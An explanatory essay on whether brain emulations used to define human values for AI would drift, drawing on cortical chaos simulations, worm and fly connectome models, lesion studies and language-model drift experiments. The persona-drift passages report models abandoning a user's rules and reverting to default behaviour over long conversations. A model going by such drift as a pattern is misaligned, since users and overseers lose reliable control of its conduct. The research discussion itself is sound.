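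They saved the complete state of the simulation and resumed it twice with different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the difference between the two runs' neuron voltages had passed half its final level. After about 400 milliseconds, the runs were no more alike than runs that had never shared a state. With the noise switched off, a single extra spike caused a similar but slower divergence, as did a current so weak that it shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds.

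Nolte and colleagues then fed the model signals that other researchers had recorded on their way to the cortex while a rat's whiskers moved. Only the noise differed between runs. The responses became more alike, and a small group of neurons fired at almost exactly the same moments each time. Even in the layer where the incoming fibres were most common, they made up only 7% of the connections onto neurons. When the researchers replaced the network's own response with a recording of its spontaneous activity, most of the reliability disappeared, so the circuit must have been amplifying the signal. *Intrinsic chaos control in cortical circuits*, a more recent paper, calls this mixture of irregular firing and consistent responses a "variability paradox" and asks how the cortex achieves it.

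Nolte and colleagues also found that the circuit's synapses were already so noisy that an additional random disturbance changed the speed of divergence only if it moved a neuron's voltage by more than about 1 millivolt. This somewhat supports the idea that an emulation's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.

The circuit was more sensitive to changes in the balance between excitation and inhibition, which the researchers altered by changing the concentration of calcium around the cells. Too little calcium made responses unreliable, while too much made the network fire in all-or-nothing bursts that no longer distinguished one stimulus from another. A constant error in this balance could therefore change how an emulation responds to the world, even if random errors in individual cells did not.

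### Whether the exact path matters

An emulation that leaves the brain's exact path loses the sequence of spikes that the source person would have had, but it is hard to see why she should mind. If she could live yesterday afternoon again with different noise in her synapses, her own neurons would take a new path in under a second, and nobody would say that her principles had changed. She explains a belief by giving the reasons that persuaded her, and she can usually give them again a week later, long after the spikes that accompanied them have gone.

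According to AI Impacts, if some intermediate scale is not chaotic, the disorder below it averages out and does not affect larger-scale processes. Even a chaotic system can respond reliably. The part of a rabbit's brain that processes smell is normally chaotic, but when the rabbit encounters a smell it has learned, the activity settles into a rhythm specific to that smell. Understanding an argument may involve something similar, though it is far more complicated than recognising a smell.

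Chaos could still influence what someone thinks about next. A small fluctuation might determine which example comes to mind, or whether her attention wanders just before a difficult step. If that example then sets the direction of a year's work, the fluctuation has a lasting effect. This widens the range of verdicts across reruns of the same reflection. But the source person's brain fluctuates too, and if the emulation's fluctuations are of the same kind, it could still reach each verdict as often as the person would.

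However, according to AI Impacts, chaotic dynamics in people are often "multistable", meaning the system can settle into any of several patterns of activity, each with its own statistics. Two runs can therefore differ in their general character as well as in their details. A long spell of low mood might be a human example. If an emulation fell into such spells slightly more often than the source person, and judged more harshly during them, the errors would no longer cancel out.

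### Noise, bias and a restoring pull

A simple model shows when drift, the build-up of error in the emulated person's dispositions, becomes serious. Let x be the difference between some disposition of the emulated person, such as the weight she gives to the suffering of strangers, and the same disposition in the source person at the same stage of the same reflection. If a good argument would have moved both of them equally, x stays the same. Choose the scale so that 1 is the typical difference between two people. Each simulated day changes x by the rule

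x(tomorrow) = (1 − k) · x(today) + b + noise.

Here b is the daily bias, the noise is a random amount with standard deviation σ, and k is the strength of any pull back towards the source person.

Without a pull, the bias adds up to nb after n days. The noise grows only as σ√n, because random steps in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose b is 0.001 and σ is 0.01, so the daily noise is ten times as large as the daily bias. The table shows the results with no pull and with a pull of 0.01 a day.

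| Simulated time | Bias, no pull | Noise, no pull | Bias, with pull | Noise, with pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 1 year | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 10 years | 3.7 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 100 years (36,500 days) | 36.5 | 1.9 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

With no pull, the bias equals the noise after 100 days and is nineteen times as large after a century. A drift of 36.5 is unrealistic, since it would make the emulated person unlike any human being, and something would presumably stop it sooner. But the calculation shows that a daily error much too small for anyone to notice would change her completely over a century if nothing opposed it.

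A weak pull is enough to prevent this. The bias settles at b/k, or 0.1, where the daily push equals the daily correction. The noise settles at σ/√(2k − k²), or about 0.07. Halving the pull to 0.005 would double the bias to 0.2 and raise the noise to 0.1. Over long periods, the error therefore depends mostly on whether there is a pull and how strong it is relative to the bias.

Several things might limit how far errors grow. Brains have mechanisms that keep the activity of their cells within normal limits. The emulated person could reread her old arguments, or talk to colleagues who remember what she used to think. Moral reasoning may also correct some errors, but that is a separate question.

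However, the model assumes that the pull is towards the source person, and an emulation's pull comes from its own machinery. If that machinery is slightly wrong, it may pull her towards the wrong resting point. If that point is off by 0.5, the remaining bias of 0.1 brings her total error to 0.6, and she would seem steady to anyone watching once she settled there.

A pull towards the person the emulated person was on the day of the scan would undo drift, but it would also undo changes of mind for which she had good reasons. If a new argument would have persuaded the source person, but the emulated person kept slipping back to her old view, the gap between them would widen.

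### Why learning rules are the likeliest source of bias

Errors in the scan happen once, so they may leave the emulated person with slightly wrong dispositions from the start, but they do not push her further from the original person each day. Most errors made while the emulation is running, such as rounding errors, are close to random and grow slowly.

Errors in the rules for learning behave differently because they keep pushing in the same direction. An emulation needs these rules to determine how experience strengthens or weakens each connection between neurons, and it applies them constantly at every connection. If a rule left a group of connections 0.01% stronger each day than it should, after a century they would be about 38 times as strong as they should be, unless another mechanism scaled them back. Learning also gradually overwrites what the scan recorded, so after enough simulated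 years, the emulated person's habits of thought will depend more on the learning rules than on the scan.

Izhikevich and Edelman's model shows how much a learning rule can change a network in a short time. The rule adjusted each connection according to the order in which the two cells fired, and a simulated dopamine signal controlled the speed of the changes. When the researchers first started the network, its activity died out almost immediately. They then supplied a steady trickle of random input and let the rule operate for half an hour of simulated time, after which the network stayed active without the input.

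They also simplified their model by letting only the excitatory connections learn, while the inhibitory ones stayed fixed. This was reasonable for a study of short-term brain activity, but over many years of reflection it might shift the balance of excitation and inhibition. Reliable responses depended on that balance in Nolte and colleagues' simulations.

Learning rules are also hard to check. A scan of a preserved brain shows its connections at one moment, so researchers have to infer how those connections change from other experiments. Those experiments can reveal a rule that goes wrong within days but are unlikely to reveal one that makes someone slightly less patient each decade. If the data don't determine slow changes like this, the search for the shortest program in Christiano's definition would select the learning rule for its simplicity.

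### Messages passed between language models

Nobody can yet watch an emulated person think for a century. Language models provide a rough analogy, because researchers can feed a model its own output hundreds of times and measure what changes.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, did this with a version of the game of telephone. They gave a language model a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and asked it to share the important parts with the next AI. A fresh copy of the model received only that message and the same instruction, and the process continued for 100 steps. They repeated the chain 100 times and tracked 26 details from the article.

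On average, about 9 of the 26 details survived. Most of the losses occurred in the first 20 steps, after which the message hardly changed. The basic story tended to survive, while percentages, quotations, attributions and expressions of doubt disappeared. In the other experiments, texts that began with different degrees of certainty converged on the same moderate confidence. When a text contained competing arguments, the strong ones remained and weaker but valid ones were lost. Readers found the final versions more credible than the originals but remembered fewer of the facts.

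This resembles drift with a restoring pull, except that the pull was towards the way the model tends to write, not towards the original text. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) similarly reports that repeated rewriting drew texts towards particular levels of several properties. The effect was stronger for toxicity than for length, and it depended on the model and the instructions.

Some chains don't settle so neatly. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), a story passed through 50 models changed in bursts, with stable periods between them. The word "magic" lasted almost to the end, while "learn" vanished after a few steps. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models repeatedly translated a text out of English and back. Distortion built up as the chains became longer, and adding more languages or models often made it worse. A chain can therefore change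 even after a long stable period, and the form of the drift depends on the task.

These experiments are a poor guide to how quickly an emulated person would change. Each model in a chain had no memory except the message in front of it, whereas she would remember her earlier thinking. Ghafouri and Ferrara also asked the models for the important parts, which encouraged them to leave things out. Their results are more relevant to one thinker leaving notes for another.

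### Character in long conversations

Other researchers study whether a language model keeps the same character, or "persona", throughout a long conversation, which is closer to a single mind that goes on thinking. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Li and colleagues (2024) found significant drift within eight rounds when they had a model talk to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports their suggestion that this happens because the original instructions have less and less influence as the conversation grows. It also cites work in which models gradually stopped following a user's rules and returned to their default behaviour.

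*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of three models along a direction associated with their usual role as an assistant. The models drifted from this role most often in conversations about philosophy and in those resembling therapy, and mostly stayed stable in conversations about programming. This is not encouraging for an emulated person, who would be spending centuries on philosophy. A community of copies would not necessarily steady her either. Baltaji and colleagues (2024) found that telling a group of models to debate made their personas less stable, a result also summarised in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*.

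Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, did find drift in programming sessions. They collected 57 long sessions of people working with AI coding tools. They copied a session at various points and, in the copy, asked the model an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. A model that would normally deny having preferences might name a favourite. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. In a test of 23 models on one representative session, 17 moved away from their usual manner by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. These results do not necessarily conflict with those in *The Assistant Axis*, which measured internal activity instead of answers to personal questions.

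The drift in these sessions was often present at the first measurement and then persisted. It did not build up steadily. Excerpts from an unrelated session, or from the same session in scrambled order, caused comparable drift, so the drift did not depend on the particular history. In most models, a short reminder of the intended role and an example of how to answer restored the original manner. Control experiments suggested that the interruption itself may have caused much of this recovery.

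These findings concern changes in a model's manner, which may have little to do with its values. Ding and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that a model has a lasting identity that could change. The models' connections also stay fixed during a conversation, while the text they respond to grows. An emulated person's connections would change as she thought, so faulty learning rules could affect her in a way they could not affect these models. Still, the experiments show that a long history can alter a mind's responses even when its connections stay fixed, and that such changes are sometimes easy to reverse.

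### Ageing without a body

A perfect emulation might also change in ways that make a very long reflection less useful. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future society of emulated people, the economist Robin Hanson argues that their minds would become less flexible the more time they experienced. People tend to get better at what they already know and worse at learning unfamiliar things. An emulation could avoid the part of this decline caused by the body's decay, but Hanson thinks much of it comes from adapting to particular tasks and circumstances. He compares minds to large software systems, which become harder to modify as programmers add to them. He therefore expects old emulations to retire and younger copies to take over their work.

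If he is right, someone who has been reflecting for three hundred years may understand a new argument and still be unable to rethink everything it affects. Her verdict would then depend heavily on what she concluded in her first century. This rigidity would not be an error in the emulation, because the source person would presumably have become just as rigid if she had lived as long, and an emulation that stayed as flexible as a young person would differ from her.

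Hanson's argument is an extrapolation, since nobody has lived close to three hundred years. Still, someone writing an indirect definition of values might prefer to let the person think for a shorter time, or to restart her periodically.

### Restarting from a saved state

An emulated person could think for a month, write down what she had learned, and hand over to a new copy made from the original scan. On Christiano's idealized computer, she could do this as often as she liked. Each copy would start from the same scan, and none would run long enough to drift far.

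With the daily bias of 0.001 used earlier and no pull, a copy would drift only 0.03 from its starting point in 30 days, and noise would contribute about 0.05. A century of thought would take about 1,217 of these 30-day periods. If the notes contained none of the drift, the last copy would be as close to the source person as the first.

The notes would probably carry some trace of the drift. A copy that had become slightly less moved by suffering would describe the arguments a little differently, and the next copy would learn from that description. Suppose each copy passes on a fraction f of its total drift. The drift then levels off at 0.03/(1 − f), which puts the copies 0.06 away from the source person if f is one half, and 0.3 away if f is nine tenths. If each copy passes on all of its drift, the drift never levels off and reaches 36.5 after a century, just as it would without restarts.

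Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains suggest which kinds of error would pass from one copy to the next. If doubts and sources disappear first, one copy's tentative suggestion could reach a later copy as an established result. In long sessions, coding tools compress the earlier conversation to save space, and Ding and colleagues found that this neither reliably removed the drift nor made it worse.

Copies could keep every original note so that later copies could check the summaries against them. But if each copy wrote ten pages, the last one would inherit about 12,000 pages. At 300 pages a day, she would need 40 days to read them, and she has only 30. She could sample the archive or specialise in one part of it, but she would have to trust her predecessors for the rest.

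Restarting may also lose moral understanding that comes from living with a question for years and can't be written down. Each new copy would start with the source person's original prejudices and have to be argued out of them again. She might reject a conclusion that earlier copies took decades to accept. This could be a useful check on drift, but it could also keep the reflection from ever getting beyond what she can absorb in a month.

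Restarts don't help with errors in the scan either, because every copy begins with the same ones. If the scan made her slightly too impatient, all 1,217 copies would be too impatient, and comparing their conclusions would not expose the mistake.

### Question-answer intervals and chains of delegates

Tamsin Leake, an AI alignment researcher, built the idea of short runs into a definition of values called the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI. A real person receives a computer file containing a question and has a fixed period, perhaps a day, to write an answer. The definition then uses what that person would have written if the file had contained a different question. In the answer, the person can request another interval with a new question, so a long investigation becomes a series of short ones that each begin with the same person at the same moment.

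This removes most of the opportunity for her brain to drift. Everything carried from one interval to the next must go through the files, so the problems with notes remain, and they are worse if the interval is only a day. She also stays in her ordinary surroundings, which avoids some of the strangeness of waking up inside an idealized computer. The AI still needs an accurate account of what she would have done. Because a different file would soon put her neurons on a different path, she might have given any of a range of answers, and the definition has to select one or combine them somehow.

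*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, proposes defining how good a future is through the judgments of people who might live in it while an AI protects them, rather than through those of an emulated person in isolation. Someone today delegates the decision to a person slightly later, for example to herself after more time to think. That person delegates to someone later still, and the opinion of the last person in the chain counts. Christiano preferred this to his 2012 proposal partly because hypothetical people in very unfamiliar conditions might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. He wanted everyone in the chain to be as similar as possible to the people who will really exist.

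No scan is necessary, and the people's brains follow the right learning rules because they are real brains. The errors come from the AI's predictions about these people. One reader pointed out that the later people in the chain might live in worlds that the AI considers very improbable, and that an AI could become powerful without learning to predict such people well. Christiano replied that he would delegate only to people much like those in the world the AI brings about. He also acknowledged that they might recognize a mistake in their past but keep quiet about it, because admitting it would lead the AI to choose a future in which they never exist.

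A chain of delegates can drift as well. Each person compares the next one with herself, and a change of 0.001 is too small for her to object to. After 36,500 steps, the last person could be someone the first would never have chosen, even though each person approved of her successor. The definition could require the first person to approve some of the later delegates directly. But the longer these delegates had been thinking, the harder it would be for her to tell whether they had drifted or had learned something she had not.

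## What present brain emulations reproduce and leave out

Researchers have built working models of the nervous systems of worms and fruit flies, and of small parts of the brains of fish and mice. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and no result so far concerns moral reasoning. But comparing the animal models with living animals shows how much of a brain's activity follows from its wiring, and what errors occur when a model is based on little else.

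Researchers make a connectome, a map of the connections in a nervous system, by slicing and imaging a preserved brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), sets a minimum standard for calling a model an emulation. The model must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate connectome, distinguish cell types and run on the timescale of single spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues also scored existing models on ten aspects of realism, and none did well on all ten.

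### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers published its connectome in 1986. Forty years later, no model reproduces everything the worm does.

OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, models the worm from its ion channels up to its moving body. Electrical recordings exist for only a few of those channels, so the project borrowed values from other species. Its simulated worm can crawl, but in the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the neurons to the body but not from the body to the neurons.

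BAAIWorm, from 2024, adds feedback from the body to the brain. It models 136 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and gives them a body with 96 muscles. Its builders compared five of the neuron models with electrical recordings, then adjusted the connections until the correlations between neurons' activity resembled those in living worms. This resemblance is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem, because they tuned the model to produce it. The simulated worm zigzags towards attractive chemicals as a real one does.

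Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modeling the biology. These networks, which are simulations in the sense used here, could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. If accuracy kept improving with more data at the same rate, predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

One experiment suggests why the connectome has been less useful than people hoped. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in living worms and measured how the signal spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signal often took routes that the connectome does not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with. Many of these chemicals are neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules whose effects can last from seconds to hours. According to Zanichelli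 and colleagues, no worm simulation includes neuropeptides.

The worm models also don't represent any particular worm. The 1986 connectome combined parts of five animals, and later work found that 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex. These differences matter little for studying how worms crawl, but an emulation of a person has to reproduce what distinguishes her from other people.

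### Feeding and grooming in a model fly

Connectomes have been more useful in the fruit fly, whose brain has up to about 140,000 neurons. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled 127,400 of these neurons and their 50 million synapses. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. All the model neurons have the same properties. The strength of a connection depends on how many synapses it has, and software predicted whether each connection excites or inhibits. The researchers adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse, using what they already knew about how sugar makes flies feed.

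It is debatable whether this model meets the minimum standard for an emulation. It covers about 91% of the neurons, which meets the 2025 report's 90% threshold for a "whole brain" but not the website's 95% threshold. It also barely distinguishes between cell types.

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis to feed. When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired in every simulation. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

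They also activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, both in the model and in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but 4 of them did have one. In total, 101 of the 106 predictions (95%) were correct. But only 14 of the types had any effect in living flies, so a model that always predicted "no effect" would have scored 87%. Across all 164 predictions the researchers could test, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding this experiment.

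Some of the correct predictions were surprising, which makes them better evidence than the percentages. The model predicted that a group of taste neurons known as Ir94e, which researchers had thought attracted flies to food, would suppress feeding except when the sugar was strong. Experiments confirmed both the suppression and the exception. The model was also right about two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, which connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The synapse counts alone suggest that both groups would activate it, but the model correctly predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would do so strongly. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the other group's effect, although nobody has yet checked this in a living fly. These results suggest that the model has captured some of the mechanism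 behind the fly's behaviour.

The model's mistakes also seem to come from mechanisms it leaves out. It wrongly predicted that a neuron type called Phantom would have no effect on feeding. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron that probably holds feeding back, so activating Phantom in a living fly would remove this restraint. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so there is no restraint to remove. The model also failed on a neuron type called Usnea, which seems to work through neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues expect their approach to do badly wherever constant inhibition or neuromodulators (chemicals that change how neurons respond) matter.

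These tests measure the immediate reactions of a simulated fly that cannot learn and never becomes hungry or tired. They also compare it with flies other than the one whose connectome it uses. Even genetically identical flies have their own lasting habits, such as a tendency to turn left. A faithful emulation of one fly should share that fly's habits, but none of the tests measured this.

### Why wiring leaves activity open

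A connectome shows which neurons connect and how many synapses join them. It does not show the exact strength of a synapse, how long it takes to act, or the electrical properties of the neurons (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*).

The same map of connections can produce different functions, depending on when a neuron fires and whether its inputs excite or inhibit it. Suppose neuron C receives ten synapses from neuron A and ten from neuron B, and each active synapse adds one unit of excitation. If C fires at 15 units, it fires only when both A and B are active. If it fires at 5 units, either is enough. If it fires at 5 units but B's synapses inhibit it, it fires only when A is active and B is not.

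Tests may also fail to show which function a circuit has. If A and B are always active together in the tests, thresholds of 15 and 5 give the same results. The results differ only when A or B is active alone.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) examined how far wiring determines activity in a real circuit. They modelled the motion-detecting part of the fly's visual system, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types. They assumed that all neurons of one type had the same properties, which left 734 unknown parameters. They set these by training the model to judge movement in film clips, because this is roughly what the circuit does, rather than by fitting them to recordings of the fly's brain.

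The researchers did this 50 times with the same wiring, producing versions that performed similarly but had different values for the unknown numbers. They compared the ten best versions with the results of 26 earlier studies. Across those ten, the model's median prediction was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference for brightening or darkening was already established. The model also identified the neurons known to detect the direction of motion.

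When the unknown numbers were random, the model still predicted the preference for brightening or darkening well, but it predicted the direction of motion poorly. In this circuit, the wiring largely determined the first property but not the second. Shiu and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from research on worms and on a small circuit in crustaceans, where the connections limit the possible mechanisms but don't determine which one operates.

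Training on a task worked for the fly because its visual system is presumably good at detecting motion. There is no comparable task for a person's moral reasoning. Engineers could train an emulation to reason well about ethics, but that would replace the person's standards with their own. They could instead train it to match the person's recorded answers, but very different mechanisms can give the same answers. For example, Cowley and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the behaviour of courting flies, including flies with particular neurons silenced. Zanichelli and colleagues report that its predictions of neural activity had only a 35% correlation with recordings.

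Recording someone's brain activity would help determine how their neurons work, but nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and recordings alone are often not enough. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend activating or silencing chosen neurons and measuring the effects. They expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, so they suggest learning how structure relates to function in small animals and applying this to larger brains.

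Emulating a person this way would mean estimating the properties of most neurons from their type. An error in the estimate for one type would bias all the neurons of that type in the same direction.

If many combinations of parameter values produce the same behaviour, an emulation doesn't need to match the exact ones in the source person's brain. However, the 50 model flies could all detect motion because researchers selected them for that ability, and they may differ in any other respect. Likewise, several emulations of a person might agree on every question that anyone had asked her and still reach different verdicts on new ones.

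### Flies in virtual bodies

Eon Systems, a startup that aims to eventually emulate human brains, has connected a model fly brain to a simulated body. In a video, the fly walks, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. Co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called the system the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. The body is NeuroMechFly v2, from researchers in Lausanne, and the brain is essentially the model by Philip Shiu and his colleagues. Eon's own contribution is the link between brain and body, which it had not released when The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared.

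The connectome Eon used covered only the fly's brain, so Eon could not trace the motor neurons that run to the body. According to Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario*, the system matches signals from the brain to movement patterns already in the body model. The emulated brain may therefore determine when the fly walks, while the body model produces the walking movements. Other researchers have trained ordinary artificial networks to control a simulated fly's walking and flight without a connectome, so lifelike movement is weak evidence that a brain emulation is faithful.

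Cuarto Poder says that the system reproduced behaviour with 91% accuracy, but this appears to be the earlier model's score on its 164 predictions, most of which concerned the effect of activating or silencing particular neurons. If so, it does not measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one. Shiu now works for Eon and co-wrote the 2025 report on the state of the field, which discloses that he holds equity in the company.

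In 2026, the release of a connectome that includes a male fly's nerve cord as well as its brain prompted a wave of online demonstrations in which virtual flies played video games and traded cryptocurrency. The nerve cord carries signals between brain and body, so this connectome could eventually help with the problem Eon had to work around. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not show a complete loop from sensation to movement, and that "we have not uploaded flies". The creator of one, in which a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, acknowledged that it worked on only one track. Other projects added a flexible controller on top of the connectome or retrained its connections, so that the fly's wiring no longer mattered much.

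### From flies to mammals

In larval zebrafish, models that use partial connectomes have predicted activity in the circuit that holds the eyes steady. In mice, the largest densely mapped piece of brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which contains about 120,000 of the animal's 70 million neurons. Researchers have carefully checked only a small fraction of the mapped neurons, so models of mouse cortex rely on estimated connections.

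The largest comparable map of a human brain also covers about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. Researchers had identified roughly 16,000 cells in it and fully checked 104 of them. Some groups have run simulations with about as many neurons as a human brain, but they used simplified neurons to test whether computers could handle the scale, and the simulations do not reproduce anyone's thoughts. Zanichelli and colleagues describe them as feasibility tests.

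The success with flies may not carry over to people. Mineault notes that fly brains are much alike and that their function depends largely on their wiring, while learning shapes more of what mammalian cortex does. A map of one fly's brain is therefore a fairly good guide to another's. A person's moral views presumably depend a great deal on what she has learned, and therefore on details that differ between people.

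### What the models omit

The models differ in what they leave out, and a more detailed model of the neurons is not always more complete in other respects.

| Part | What it does | How current models treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Neuromodulators and neuropeptides | Change how neurons respond, for seconds or hours | Shiu and colleagues treat dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitation; worm models omit neuropeptides |
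| Plasticity | Changes connections with experience | The model fly of Shiu and colleagues has fixed connections and cannot learn |
| Glia | Cells other than neurons that influence neural activity | Both fly models omit them |
| Electrical synapses | Pass current directly between neurons | Shiu and colleagues omit them; BAAIWorm includes them |
| Spontaneous activity | Keeps some neurons firing without a stimulus | The model fly of Shiu and colleagues has none |
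| Shape of neurons | Affects how a neuron combines its inputs | The fly models mostly treat neurons as points; BAAIWorm represents their shape |
| Hormones | Carry chemical signals from glands to the brain | Both fly models omit them |
| Body | Supplies sensations and carries out movements | BAAIWorm and Eon's fly have mechanical bodies |

Moral reflection requires plasticity, because someone who cannot learn cannot change her mind and remember why. Omitting neuromodulators is also a serious concern, since drugs that act on serotonin and dopamine can affect moral judgment.

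### Mandelbaum's argument

Mandelbaum (2022) argues in *Everything and More* that a connectome, the brain's wiring diagram, would not capture everything in a person's mind, because things smaller than a neuron can affect the mind without changing the wiring. A drug can make someone calm, sleepy or excited within minutes, probably without altering a single connection. In the worm, neuromodulators affect every neuron and synapse. Hormones such as testosterone and cortisol, which are also missing from the connectome, influence aggression.

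He concludes that a copy of the wiring would leave out much of a person's character. The copy of an energetic person might be sluggish. It might also have no motives, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, and a wiring diagram may not be enough to produce feelings. Without motives it would do nothing. It might not have beliefs either, if a state counts as a belief partly because it combines with desires to produce action.

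Mandelbaum's point about chemistry is a convincing objection to copying only the wiring. The model fly's trouble with Usnea and the signals that bypass the worm's synapses illustrate it on a small scale. But most of the model fly's predictions were correct without any of this chemistry, so the wiring is enough for some behaviour. Moral reasoning is probably more like a mood than like extending a proboscis, since patience and sympathy affect which considerations a person takes seriously.

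But his examples don't fully establish that a brain's structure leaves out character. A drug comes from outside, but in ordinary life the brain largely controls its own supply of serotonin, and the connectome includes the neurons that release it. A person's usual calmness may depend on how many of these neurons she has, where they connect and how many receptors the receiving cells carry. A scan could in principle record all of this. Expansion microscopy, an imaging technique, already lets researchers label particular proteins while tracing connections.

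Adding such details means emulating at a finer level than the wiring, as Sandberg and Bostrom's levels 6 and above do. Mandelbaum accepts that this might preserve the mind, but objects that it would require far more data, perhaps down to individual molecules, which would put emulation much further off. This is a strong objection to forecasts that human emulation will arrive within a few decades. It is weaker against Christiano's definition, which never requires anyone to run the emulation, although the data about the person would still have to be enough to determine her chemistry.

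The part about feelings depends on a disputed theory of consciousness, which Mandelbaum does not claim is true. The verdict depends on whether the emulation's motives have the same effects as the source person's, such as keeping her attention on a problem or making her reluctant to accept a cruel conclusion. An emulation with no motives would be useless, but the failure would be obvious. One with the right wiring but slightly wrong chemistry could be more dangerous, because it would still reason fluently while caring a little less about some things than she does.

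### Whether an emulation needs a body

Some philosophers hold that the body is part of the mind and that moving around is a form of thinking. If so, a brain emulated without a body would not think as the source person does. A weaker version of the argument is that many motives begin in the body. Hunger, tiredness, pain and sexual desire all depend on signals from outside the brain, and an emulation that never received those signals would gradually lose the concerns they produce.

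Mandelbaum thinks the lack of a body is a small obstacle, because anyone able to copy a whole brain could also do the much easier job of giving it sensations, a way to move and objects to interact with. The worm and fly models partly support this view, since researchers have already built simulated bodies for both.

But these bodies have only muscles, joints and surfaces, with no glands or digestion, and bodily chemistry affects motives even in flies. Zanichelli and colleagues mention that hungry flies often prefer cooler places and well-fed flies warmer ones. After mating, proteins in the male's seminal fluid make a female lay more eggs and temporarily refuse to mate again. A virtual body that walked perfectly would produce none of these changes. Mandelbaum's own examples of hormones from the adrenal and sex glands show that an emulated brain needs more from a body than sensations and movement.

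An emulation could do without a complete simulated body as long as it received the signals that the body sends to the brain. A fairly simple model might produce those accurately enough. Researchers could measure a living person's hormones, heartbeat and digestion over months and give the emulation similar patterns.

Deciding what the bodily signals should be is harder once the reflection has lasted longer than a human life. The source person's hormones would have changed as she aged, and no measurement can show what they would have been at three hundred. Keeping her body at forty would preserve the motives she has at that age, but it would also prevent changes she might have gone through by sixty and welcomed. Engineers can simulate a body that ages or one that stays at forty, but they would have to decide which to treat as hers.

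## Experiments that change moral judgment by changing the brain

An emulation with slightly wrong chemistry or a badly modelled brain region might reach different moral conclusions from the original person. Models of worms and flies cannot show whether it would, so the nearest evidence comes from people whose brains have changed through injury, surgery, drugs or magnetic stimulation. Each of these changes resembles an error that an emulation might contain, though sometimes only loosely. Some considerably alter particular kinds of moral judgment, while others have had no effect that researchers have detected.

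### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low in the front of the brain and close to the midline, helps to produce emotions, especially social ones such as compassion, shame and guilt. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) reports tests on six people with damage to this region on both sides. All had acquired the damage as adults, four from a burst blood vessel and two from tumour surgery. Their intelligence was generally normal, but emotionally charged pictures, such as scenes of mutilation, no longer produced the usual skin response. Interviews and family reports also pointed to losses of empathy, embarrassment and guilt, which were severe in five of the six.

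The comparison groups were 12 healthy people and 12 people with brain damage that spared the regions thought to matter for emotion. Everyone read 50 short scenarios and said whether they would take a proposed action. Eighteen scenarios had no moral content. Eleven involved "impersonal" choices, such as diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The other 21 involved "personal" choices, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

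The patients differed from the other groups only on the 13 personal scenarios that divide ordinary people, such as smothering one's baby to save a number of people. On these, a patient's odds of approving were 4.7 times those of a healthy participant and 5.4 times those of a participant with damage elsewhere. If 20% of healthy people approve of an action, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that about 54% of patients do. On the other eight personal scenarios, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, all the patients and almost everyone else said no.

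Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients were relying on rules they still knew, including one that favours helping as many people as possible and another that forbids harming people. When the only reason for the harm is convenience, following these rules leads to the usual answer. When the rules conflict, most people's strong aversion to hurting someone helps them decide, but the patients lacked this aversion.

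Later findings are mostly consistent with this. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists nine other studies in which people with vmPFC damage, other frontal injuries or dementia affecting the frontal lobes approved of such harms more often than comparison groups did. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* adds evidence about the mechanism. Healthy people whose skin responds more strongly to a dilemma are less likely to endorse the harm, whereas vmPFC patients endorse it without first showing this response.

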